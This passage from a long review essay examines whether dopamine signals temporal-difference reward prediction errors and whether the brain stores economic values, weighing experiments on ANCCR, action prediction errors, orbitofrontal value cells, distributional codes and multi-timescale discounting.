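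Two earlier experiments fit this pattern. In mice that ran back and forth along a track, the ramps faded over long training and returned when the experimenters changed which place held which reward. In rats that ran through a maze, whether a rat found a reward at a goal affected the ramp on its next visit, even if it came by another route. A plain TD learner would have changed only the values along the route it had taken.

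However, the model's formula implies that a mouse that pauses on the track should have a positive error for as long as it stands there. To match recordings from an experiment with such a pause, the modellers switched off the computed value while the animal was still. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that ramps appear in conditioning tasks only when the gaps between trials are short relative to the trials, and the model gives no obvious reason for this either. Silencing the connection from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would test the model directly, because it should abolish the ramps if the model is right.

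### Looking back from a reward to its cause

Namboodiri's group thinks that such repairs are a mistake and that dopamine does not signal a TD error at all. Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick after eating at a new restaurant. That person didn't need to keep a running prediction of nausea during the meal. They only need to look back, once the nausea starts, for what might have caused it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. The theory is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

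In ANCCR, every cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its average of each cue's trace strength at reward times. It then subtracts the trace's average strength across all times. If the difference is positive, the cue comes before rewards more often than expected by chance.

This is knowledge about the past, and the animal needs a prediction. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

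P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

On one theory, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the animal to learn what causes it. The animal combines backward and forward associations into a map of causes and subtracts whatever other cues already explain. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones, and 10 of them lead to the only 10 drops of juice it gets. A tone came before every drop, so the backward probability (that a tone preceded a given drop) is 1. Drops are a tenth as common as tones, so the forward probability (that a drop follows a given tone) is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

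In many standard experiments, including blocking, ANCCR and the TD rule predict similar dopamine responses. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two predictions differ, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of mice. All eleven results favoured ANCCR over the simple TD model.

| What the mice experienced | Simple TD prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Their first drops of sugar water, at random times | The response to sugar shrinks slightly with experience | It grew in every mouse |
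| 2. Shorter and longer gaps between those drops | Stronger response after a short gap | Stronger response after a long gap |
| 3. A tone, then sugar three seconds later | Dopamine response to the tone and licking develop together | Dopamine came long before licking |
| 4. A permanent change of the delay to nine seconds | Weaker response to the tone | No significant change |
| 5. The moment when sugar used to come, after that change | A dip | No dip |
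| 6. The tone without any more sugar | The response to the tone disappears as licking stops | It outlasted the licking |
| 7. Extra sugar between trials | No change in the response to the tone | It fell, faster than in test 6 |
| 8. A second tone before the first one's sugar had come | A dip at the second tone | A small rise |
| 9. Training with tone and sugar | The response moves gradually back from sugar to tone | The response to the tone simply grew |
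| 10. Two cues in a row before sugar | The response to the later cue develops first | Both grew together, then diverged |
| 11. The same, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue to the sugar | No learning | Every mouse learned |

The first test is especially hard for TD learning to explain, because the first drops were the least expected and should have caused the largest response. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which is evidence against the idea that they only gradually found out how good sugar was. The ninth test contradicts the worked example with the light and the juice, in which the error moves step by step. But another laboratory had reported such a gradual shift in mice that same year, so the evidence on this point conflicts.

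Defenders of TD learning reply that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of it. According to the essay on the teleport experiment, the ANCCR code did not produce the brief rises and falls when the essayist's group ran it on the teleport task. ANCCR also needs extra assumptions to explain why missing a reward that was 90% likely causes a deeper dip than missing one that was 10% likely.

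Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) ran a sharper test in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice with an odour, A, that was followed by water on 75% of its trials, and later gave some of them an equal amount of extra water at other times. The extra water came without warning for one group and after a new odour, C, for another. Odour A came before half of all the rewards in both groups, so a theory based on what came before the reward should make the same prediction for both.

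Mice that got water without a cue licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour fell. Mice that got water after a cue licked as before, and their dopamine response fell less. Qian and colleagues ran ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups.

TD learning can explain this through the value of the pause between trials. The error when odour A appears is γ times the value that the odour leads to, minus the value of the pause before it. If γ is 0.9, the odour leads to a value of 0.7 and the pause is worth 0.1, the error is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53. If unannounced water can come at any moment and raises the value of the pause to 0.3, the error drops to 0.33. Announced water raises the pause's value less, because the odour has to come first and the water follows seconds later.

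But this works only if the learner represents the pause in the right way. A TD model with no states for the pause predicted no change in either group, and one that timed the pause perfectly predicted a drop in both. In the best model, the mouse grew steadily more confident during the pause that the next trial was about to start. To show that they had not merely picked a convenient set of states, Qian and colleagues trained small artificial neural networks on the odours and rewards alone, using the TD error. The networks learned a similar representation of the pause.

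### What remains after extinction

Namboodiri's group has since responded with its own extra assumption, that the mice treated odours A and C as partly the same cue (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*). Every announced reward would then still have followed "an odour", which would have protected the association with A. The mice did learn about odour C unusually fast, as expected if they generalised from A, and ANCCR fits the data once this assumption is added.

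A more serious challenge in the same work concerns extinction. Under the plain TD rule, extinction removes a cue's value, so an animal should take as long to relearn the cue as it took to learn it, but animals relearn much faster. TD theorists usually explain this by supposing the animal infers a hidden change of context and stores a new value for the new context, leaving the old value intact. ANCCR has a simpler explanation. The memory that the cue came before the reward can change only when a reward arrives, so presenting the cue alone does not change it.

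This implies that giving the reward without the tone should erase the memory. In the experiment, sugar followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. One group of mice then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials mixed with B trials that still brought sugar. All the mice then went through extinction of B. When both tones brought sugar again, the first group relearned A within a few trials. The second group took as long to relearn A as it had to learn it originally, and 40% of its mice never did.

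A hidden-context model can explain that difference if the rewarded B trials made the mice think that the old context still held. Results from a third group make this explanation less plausible. These mice first went through extinction of A alone, like the first group, and only on later days had B trials with sugar. According to the model, their memory of A should by then have been protected in its old context, yet they too relearned A slowly. In other mice, otherwise treated like the second group, the experimenters used light to suppress dopamine neurons just after the sugar on B trials, and these mice kept their memory of A. The neural networks that had succeeded on the odour task did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

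### The time between rewards

ANCCR also predicts how fast animals learn. In the TD rule, the modeller chooses the learning rate α, and the rule does not tie it to the spacing of rewards. In ANCCR, the backward association changes only at rewards, while the estimates of how common rewards and cues are change continuously. To combine the association and the estimates by Bayes' rule, the animal has to base both on the same stretch of its past, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each reward must count ten times as much.

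Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* by giving mice sugar water after a short tone. Mice needed 94 trials to learn when trials were about a minute apart, but only 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half, so the additional pairings in the first group did not speed up learning. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

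The same proportion held for pauses of half a minute and five minutes but not for an hour, when the mice needed 3.6 trials rather than the predicted 1.3. Neither extra time in the apparatus nor the number of trials per day explained the effect. It depended on the time between rewards rather than the time between tones. When the mice had a minute between tones but only half of the tones brought sugar, they learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number.

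An ordinary TD model fitted these results badly. A TD model with ANCCR's learning rate fitted them much better, although that learning rate has no justification within TD theory, and ANCCR still did better by a factor of about 16 on a standard measure of relative support. The hybrid's partial success suggests that the results mainly concern how fast the animal learns, and that what it learns could still be a value.

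### Dopamine as a control on learning speed

If something in the brain adjusts the learning rate, it might be dopamine. That is the proposal of Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*. It has the animal learn a policy directly, like the earlier slot-machine player, who changed each tendency by

learning rate × (payout − average payout)

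The standard view is that dopamine carries something like the term in brackets, which measures whether things went better or worse than expected. The new proposal is that dopamine instead controls the learning rate, so a burst determines how much the animal changes its behaviour.

Coddington and colleagues recorded the face and body movements of untrained mice while they learned that a cue predicted a reward. The size of a mouse's first dopamine responses to reward correlated with how its behaviour later developed, but not with the development of a value-like response to the cue. The researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons at roughly natural strength and found several effects that fit a model in which dopamine sets the rate of learning, but did not fit value learning.

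In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, Coddington points out that dopamine responses to reward also persist in trained animals, although the simple account predicts that they should fade with learning. His colleague Joshua Dudman compares the learner to someone steering a boat, who should make smaller corrections as they near the right course. TD theorists attribute the remaining response to uncertainty about exactly when the reward will come, but Jeong and colleagues cite an experiment that found no such link.

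This proposal weakens claim (b) more than most of the others do, because an animal that learns this way can behave well without using a value. But it does not show that the brain has no values. The D1 neurons studied by Campbell and colleagues acquired a lasting, value-like response, which a pure policy learner would not need. Both kinds of learning may also occur together. Joe Paton, who directs the Champalimaud neuroscience programme in Lisbon, thinks that policy learning explains some parts of the brain better, but that TD learning may still take place in the striatum and the midbrain area that supplies it with dopamine.

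### Errors about actions, threats and neutral events

In mice navigating a virtual maze, some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues and others to movements or to the demands of the task, according to The Transmitter. Nathaniel Daw had expected nearly all of them to signal the same quantity, as early recordings had suggested.

Some of this variety comes from neurons that have little to do with reward. In the rear part of the striatum, called the tail, dopamine responds to threats and helps mice learn to avoid them. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes another signal there, the action prediction error, recorded while mice sorted sounds. It measures how far the animal's latest action departs from what it usually does in that situation. The error is large the first time a mouse turns left after a certain sound and small by the fiftieth.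 Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the turn, whether or not a reward follows.

Action prediction errors alone would entrench a bad choice as readily as a good one, and both experiments and models indicate that they cannot teach an animal which choice brings reward. When the two kinds of error work together, reward prediction errors lead the mouse to the better action, and action prediction errors then make it a stable habit. This matters when we infer values from behaviour, since an animal may repeat a choice partly because it has made that choice before.

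Other dopamine signals concern events that are neither good nor bad. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral cues cause dopamine release in mice, and that this release fades to nothing as the cues become familiar. A TD theorist could explain this by counting novelty as a small reward. That explanation is less convincing for the results in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025). In that study, rats learned that one neutral cue follows another before either had anything to do with reward. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later their errors in predicting reward.

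Dopamine also seems to be necessary for some learning of this broader kind. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward. Animals normally learn from such pairings to associate the cue with that particular reward and to treat the cue as a sign that the reward is over. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue, the animals learned neither. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal, not a value signal.

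Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues have tried to preserve the reward account by dividing the error among neurons. No dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain, so each may compute an error from only the features it receives. Suppose a mouse rounds a corner in the maze, and a picture on the wall raises its expected reward by 0.3 while its new position raises it by 0.2. Neurons with visual input would signal the 0.3 and neurons with spatial input the 0.2. The first group would seem to respond to pictures and the second to places, but their signals would add up to the full error of 0.5. The model could explain why neurons recorded in the maze differed, and it keeps TD learning. Dudman objects that it matches the general pattern of the recordings but not their numbers. Dividing a reward error into parts also does not explain why dopamine should track errors about cues that predict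 no reward.

### Does dopamine just make animals move?

A more radical view is that dopamine bursts affect an animal's current behavior but play no part in its learning. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, used force sensors to measure the slight movements of mice whose heads were held still. They found that some dopamine neurons fired when the mice pushed forward and others when they pushed backward, whether or not a reward was predictable. Differences in force and licking fully accounted for the firing patterns that researchers usually attribute to prediction errors, including the effects of a reward's size, probability and absence. Stimulating or suppressing the neurons changed how hard the mice pushed, but not what they learned.

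The correlation between force and dopamine is hard to interpret, because a mouse that expects more water is likely to lean forward harder. Force would then predict dopamine even if dopamine signalled the prediction error. The stimulation results are stronger evidence, but they conflict with the unblocking experiment, in which rats responded to the added cue later, without stimulation. A dopamine burst that only made them move would not have had that effect. It is more plausible that dopamine both signals the error and drives movement. The human drug study by Chakroun and colleagues offers tentative support for this, since it found changes in how much evidence people needed before choosing.

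Dopamine's teaching signal may be hard to pick out. Striatal dopamine fluctuates so much in mice sitting still that these fluctuations can hide the response to a reward. Nicolas Tritsch, who led the research, doubts that the receiving neurons could learn about rewards from changes in dopamine alone.

### Whether any result could refute TD learning

Modellers have reconciled TD learning with many of these results by changing the states, the inputs or the way the error combines them. Namboodiri regards this as a defect. He argues in The Transmitter that nobody has specified what states an animal uses, so modellers can choose any states that fit the data. Different experiments have led to different versions of TD learning, and he knows of no single version that explains them all. If a success for one version counts in favour of TD learning as a whole, but a failure counts only against that version,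 then no result can count against TD learning as a whole.

Paton accepts that the eleven tests may have refuted one model, but thinks they "fall far short" of refuting the whole class of TD models. His group repeated the tests and found that TD models could explain most of the data, but it had not published the work when he said this. Samuel Gershman of Harvard, who worked on Qian's study and on an earlier TD account of ramps, says he would drop the theory "on a dime" if he saw compelling evidence against it, but he doesn't think anyone has produced any yet.

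Namboodiri is right that a theory gains little support from fitting data if its states can be chosen to fit any result. But in practice modellers don't have unlimited freedom. All versions of TD learning imply that dopamine should follow changes in value over time, and the teleport experiment could have shown otherwise. Modellers have even less freedom when a network has to find its own states, and such networks failed on the memory-erasure experiments, so data can count against at least some versions. ANCCR is open to a similar complaint, because it has 12 adjustable settings and its supporters added generalisation between odours after it failed to predict a result.

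### Consequences for the value function

Several of these findings would change the theory of dopamine without ruling out a learned value function. Ramps may even reflect two kinds of value. Errors about threats and neutral cues mean that animals learn about more than value from dopamine, but this doesn't rule out their learning value from it too. If Bakhurin and colleagues were right about movement, claim (a) would lose its best evidence, but some other signal could still train predictions of reward. A modified value-learning model might also account for the effect of reward spacing on how quickly animals learn.

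The memory-erasure experiments go further. They suggest that the brain's lasting record is of what came before a reward, and that the animal works out its expectations from this record when it needs them. Such an animal still predicts reward, but it predicts the chance that a cue will lead to a reward, not the discounted sum of all later rewards, and it need not store that prediction between occasions.

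Claim (b) also includes the idea that animals *choose* by their predictions, which different evidence could undermine. A mouse that learns a policy directly can act on trained tendencies, and one that learns from action prediction errors can repeat a choice out of habit. In both cases, the brain might predict reward accurately, but those predictions would have little influence on what the mouse did next.

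## Where and in what form the brain represents value

If predictions of reward guide choice, the brain must compare very different things. A monkey choosing between grape juice and apple juice, or a person choosing between a snack and a coin, has no physical quantity to compare the options by. The standard answer in *neuroeconomics*, the branch of neuroscience that studies choices between goods, is that the brain assigns each option a value on a single scale, often called a "common currency", and picks the option with the highest value. If so, the activity of some neurons should track value on this scale, whatever the goods are.

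### The case for a common scale

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. According to WashU Medicine, this was the first concrete evidence for an idea that economists had put forward in the 18th century. Monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts, and the experimenters used these choices to work out an exchange rate. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, one drop of A is worth three of B, and the experimenter can express every offer in drops of B.

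Washington University in St. Louis lists three groups of cells from these experiments. Suppose the monkey takes one drop of A and leaves two drops of B. An *offer value* cell for juice B signals 2, whichever juice the monkey takes. A *chosen value* cell signals 3, as it would if the monkey had taken three drops of B. A *chosen juice* cell signals only that the monkey took A. Chosen value cells look most like a common currency, because their firing depends on what the drink is worth and not on which juice it is. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* reports that when the monkeys' actions varied in cost, offer value cells combined the juice with the cost of getting it.

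Experiments on people mostly use brain scanners that measure changes in blood oxygen. Researchers also need to measure how much a participant values an item. In one method, the participant bids for the item and a computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item at that price. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower bid risks missing a bargain.

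The region that follows such bids most consistently is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. In one experiment, the same part of it tracked how much people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks, according to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Another experiment used four categories of goods and found that activity in the ventral striatum and parietal cortex, as well as in this region, followed people's preferences. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that the correlation held when the researchers left out any one category.

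A 2013 meta-analysis by Bartra and colleagues pooled many of these scanning studies. According to *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, it found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum rose with subjective value for both money and primary rewards such as food. In the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some analyses and fell with it in others. These regions may respond to how much is at stake, whether a gain or a loss. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues warn in *Economic value in the Brain* (2023) that mixing so many tasks and kinds of goods may distort the resulting list of regions, and they restricted their own meta-analysis to studies that used the auction method.

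None of these regions deals only with value. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) analysed 466 imaging experiments and found that the value regions overlapped considerably with the default mode network, a set of areas that are more active when a person is not busy with an outside task. So activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex does not by itself show that someone is judging something's value.

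### Whether the activity is value at all

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and doubt that the brain normally uses a common currency. They use "value" to mean a number that gives an item's worth on a single scale for all goods, regardless of the alternatives. They accept that the brain can probably compute such a number when it has to, but they think it makes most choices without one.

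Part of their case is that a neuron can appear to encode value when it tracks something correlated with value, such as attention. A monkey pays more attention to a better offer, moves towards it more vigorously and becomes more aroused. Experimenters also infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value.

Punishments help to separate value from salience, which is how much an outcome stands out, because a large loss is salient, like a large gain, but has the opposite value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* describes such a test with 18 people. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value (p = 0.022) but not salience (p = 0.29), though with so few people this is only weak evidence that salience has no effect there. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both, which is evidence against treating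 it as a clean measure of value.

A second difficulty is that many of these neurons respond differently to an option when the alternatives change. In an early experiment that Hayden and Niv discuss, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Neurons that encoded B's worth on a fixed scale should respond the same way both times. These neurons may instead signal which option the monkey prefers, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

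Defenders attribute at least some of this to *range adaptation*. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it may spread its range of firing over whatever values are on offer. If a cell's firing can rise by 20 spikes per second and juice offers run from 0 to 2 drops, each drop adds 10 spikes per second. If offers run from 0 to 10 drops, each adds only 2. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range leaves the monkeys' preferences as they were, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. Without that correction, a brain that compared raw firing rates would treat a drop of that juice as worth a fifth as much in the wider range, and the monkeys' choices would shift. The common scale therefore survives, but it isn't in the raw firing rates of offer value cells, which something else has to interpret before they give a value.

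Hayden and Niv also point out that many experiments use only a few options, so a neural code for *which* option is present can be mistaken for a code for its value. In one study, researchers could tell from orbitofrontal activity whether a monkey was looking at an offer of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice. They could have done so even if each amount had its own arbitrary pattern of activity, unrelated to its value. As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv propose showing two offers of 0.05 ml together for the first time. If the neurons represent value, their activity should be about the same as for a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tried this.

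### Choosing without values

The other part of the argument is that an animal can choose well without values on a common scale, for example by using rules of thumb. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents, and look at the neighbourhoods only if the rents are similar. Rules like this can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of values can reproduce that pattern, since A's value would have to be larger than itself.

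An agent can also learn without option values, as the slot-machine player did with its tendencies. Hayden and Niv describe an actor trained by a critic's prediction errors, with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor can end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to choose them, because once it happens to favour one of the two best actions, training strengthens that one. Reading these tendencies as values would wrongly suggest that the second action is no better than the first and that the fourth is worthless.

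They cite a 2015 experiment in which people seem to have made this kind of mistake. Participants learned which of two symbols was better at winning and which of two others was better at avoiding a loss. To use invented numbers, the symbols in the first pair might win £1 on 75% and 25% of trials, and those in the second might lose £1 on 25% and 75%. The worse winning symbol would then be worth +25p on average and the better losing symbol −25p. When participants later had to choose between these two, they tended to pick the losing symbol. A policy learner would do this because training had strengthened its tendency to pick that symbol and weakened its tendency to pick the other.

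But a learner that stores each symbol's value relative to the average of its pair would make the same mistake. The averages are +50p and −50p, so it would value the worse winning symbol at 25 − 50 = −25p and the better losing symbol at −25 + 50 = +25p. The experiment is therefore evidence against values stored on one fixed scale, but not against stored values in general.

Hayden and Niv say explicitly that they are addressing the worth of a single item, which corresponds to *r* in the Bellman equation and not to V. Their argument therefore does not directly address claim (b), that the brain holds predictions of long-run reward and chooses by them. As with slot machines, the juice experiments can hardly distinguish *r* from V, because a choice affects only the next drink. Dopamine recordings provide better evidence that the brain predicts a sum of rewards. *Updating dopamine reward signals*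 reports that, in a task with several steps, the activity of monkey dopamine neurons closely matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and what the monkey had predicted.

Still, the criticism affects V indirectly. A value function that covers food, warmth and company has to add them together, and Hayden and Niv note that this seems to require a common unit. The critic paired with their actor predicts V, but only for the situation as a whole, so an animal built this way would meet only the first half of claim (b).

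### The reply from stimulation and silencing

Defenders of value neurons answer mainly with experiments that interfere with the neurons. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) electrically stimulated this region in monkeys. A later article, *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, says that the recordings and the stimulation together provide "a long-sought validation for the construct of value". In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) reported that the region also helps compare the values it holds.

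*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that used light to silence the lateral orbital area while mice chose between juices. The choices became more variable, and the exchange rate between the juices, meaning how much of one the mice would give up for another, changed erratically. If the area only helped the mice carry out a decision, silencing it should have made their choices more variable without changing the exchange rate.

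Other results are less favourable. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found no effect from silencing a neighbouring area. This doesn't directly contradict the mouse study, but *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or silencing the orbitofrontal cortex as conflicting overall. It also lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with any of these areas can also change an animal's decisions. In people, doctors have long associated problems in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with indecisiveness and poor judgement, as *Economic and social values in the brain* recounts, but these patients can have many other difficulties.

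The stimulation experiments show that orbitofrontal activity influences choices rather than just resulting from them. They are less decisive about what the activity represents, because stimulating the neurons could make a monkey choose juice A more often whether they signalled the value of A or a preference for it. Current evidence makes it reasonable to think that monkeys and mice compare juices using something close to values, at least after long training on exactly that kind of choice. Concluding that a person weighs a friendship against a career in the same way is a much bigger step.

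### One prediction or a whole distribution

So far, value has meant a single number for each situation, the average of what might follow. That average doesn't show how likely each outcome is, which can change the best choice. A sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 both average 5, but someone who needs 8 for the train home should take the gamble, while someone who needs only 4 should take the sure 5.

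*Distributional reinforcement learning* keeps more of this information by training many predictors instead of one. In the version that neuroscientists use most, each predictor has one learning rate for positive errors, α⁺, and another for negative errors, α⁻. Modellers call a predictor "optimistic" if it learns more from good surprises and "pessimistic" if it learns more from bad ones.

Take an optimistic predictor with α⁺ = 0.08 and α⁻ = 0.02, and suppose it currently predicts 8 for the gamble. A payout of 10 is an error of +2 and raises the prediction by 0.08 × 2 = 0.16. A payout of 0 is an error of −8 and lowers it by 0.02 × 8 = 0.16. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the changes cancel on average and the prediction stays around 8. In general, a predictor V settles where

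α⁺ × (10 − V) = α⁻ × V

which gives V = 10τ, with τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻). With a sure 5, every predictor ends up at 5, because only there do the errors stop.

| Predictor | τ | Sure 5 | Even chance of 0 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Optimistic | 0.8 | 5 | 8 |

Statisticians call these numbers *expectiles*. The neutral one is the ordinary mean, and a full set of them determines the whole distribution. The method requires almost nothing beyond the TD rule. It has improved artificial agents' performance even when only the average reward matters, apparently because it helps them form better representations of their situation.

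Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons work this way. If so, a payout of 5 after the cue for the gamble should cause a burst of firing in a neuron with a prediction of 2 and a dip in one with a prediction of 8. Each neuron should therefore have its own *reversal point*, the amount of reward at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. Neurons with high reversal points should also respond more steeply to rewards above that point than to rewards below it. Recordings from mice fitted this pattern, and there is similar evidence from monkeys. But other researchers have explained the same recordings differently, and some of them doubt that the brain has a code for reward probabilities.

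A more direct test is to look in the striatum, where the predictions themselves should be. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, trained mice with six odours. Two meant no water, two meant a sure 4 µl, and two meant an even chance of 2 or 6 µl. The mice licked equally in anticipation of the sure and the variable water, and their faces, pupils and running did not reliably differ between the two. Any difference in neural activity was therefore unlikely to come from movement or from a preference for one kind of odour.

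Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. Two odours with the same distribution produced more similar activity than two odours with the same mean but different distributions. They also trained a computer program to distinguish one sure odour from one variable odour using this activity, and it then distinguished the other two better than chance. So the neurons carried some information about variability that did not depend on the particular smell. The pattern that separated sure from variable water accounted for only about 10% of the variation between types of trial, compared with about 73% for the main pattern, which separated water from no water.

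Dopamine seems to be necessary for the second pattern. Before training five mice, the researchers destroyed many of the dopamine neurons that supply one side of the ventral striatum. On that side, the difference between sure and variable water was weaker, but the difference between water and no water was as clear as on the intact side. The damaged side may have kept its signal for average value because some dopamine neurons survived or because the other half of the brain supplied it. Lowet and colleagues also mention the more radical possibility that the brain does not need dopamine to learn average value, which would count strongly against claim (a) in its usual form.

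The striatum's D1 neurons mostly reflected the upper end of the distribution, and its D2 neurons the lower end. When the researchers used light to switch one type on or off just before the water was due, the changes in licking fitted this model better than the alternatives they tried. This links the neurons to behaviour, but the mice had not used the information about the distribution on their own, since they licked the same for a certain 4 µl as when they could get either 2 or 6 µl.

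A brain could also handle risk by keeping one average and a separate estimate of how uncertain it is. O'Neill and Schultz (2015), in *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, found neurons that signal risk and mostly do not signal value, which would fit this scheme. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, favour the distributional account for nearby parts of the brain. Both accounts could be right, and under either one, the textbook value function leaves out information that the brain records because it keeps only a single average.

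### How far ahead the prediction looks

The standard value function also differs from people and animals in how it discounts delayed rewards. It multiplies a reward D steps away by γᴰ, which psychologists call *exponential* discounting. People and animals usually behave more as if they divided the reward by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. Under this *hyperbolic* discounting, value drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

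The difference shows up as a change of mind when the same choice is moved ten days into the future. Someone is first offered £10 now or £15 tomorrow, and then £10 in ten days or £15 in eleven days.

| Discounting per day | £10 now or £15 tomorrow | £10 in 10 days or £15 in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.6 | 10 against 9: takes £10 | 0.060 against 0.054: takes £10 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 10 against 7.5: takes £10 | 0.91 against 1.25: takes £15 |
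| Average of γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.3 | 10 against 9: takes £10 | 1.74 against 2.35: takes £15 |

A hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the £15 but takes the £10 when the day comes. An exponential discounter never reverses a choice like this, because adding ten days to both delays multiplies both values by the same factor.

The last row shows that a group of exponential predictors can produce the reversal together, although none of them reverses alone. The predictor with γ = 0.9 always assigns a higher value to the £15, and the one with γ = 0.3 always assigns a higher value to the £10. When the money is close, the difference between the two values is larger for the γ = 0.3 predictor, so the group prefers the £10. Ten days ahead, that predictor assigns almost no value to either amount, so the γ = 0.9 predictor determines the group's preference. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference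 Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a TD learner out of many small exponential discounters and found that its overall discounting was hyperbolic.

An animal might also have good reason to discount this way. Sousa (2024), in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a squirrel that buries an acorn. A competitor may find the acorn, a fungus may rot it, or the squirrel may forget where it is. If the daily risk of losing the acorn were constant and known, exponential discounting would be correct. But the squirrel doesn't know the risk, so it should average over the possible rates. If the probability of a rate falls exponentially as the rate rises, with a mean rate of k, the average discount factor after a delay D is exactly 1/(1 + kD). An acorn that has lasted a month is probably in a safe place, so each further day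 of waiting adds less risk.

### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether dopamine neurons in mice discount future reward at different rates. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after a set delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Under the TD rule, a neuron's burst at the odour reflects the discounted value of the water, so how the burst shrinks with longer delays reveals the neuron's discount factor.

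Discount factors varied widely across the 50 neurons in the analysis, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward five seconds away would be discounted to about 0.5% of its size in a neuron one standard deviation below the mean, and to about 27% in a neuron one standard deviation above it. An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single dopamine neurons, but Masset and colleagues think its zero-delay condition skewed the result, because the reward came without a cue and so caused an unusually large burst.

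The same idea gives another explanation of dopamine ramps. Suppose the value of a mouse's position grows by a quarter with each step towards a reward, from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.625. For a neuron with γ = 0.8, the errors are 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0 and 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.5 = 0. With γ = 0.9 they ramp up, from +0.05 to +0.06, and with γ = 0.6 they ramp down, from −0.10 to −0.125. Of the 90 neurons that Masset and colleagues examined on a virtual track, 53 ramped up and 32 ramped down. This calculation makes the strong assumption that all the neurons share one value function. However, a version with separate value functions and a shared expectation of when the reward would come gave similar results.

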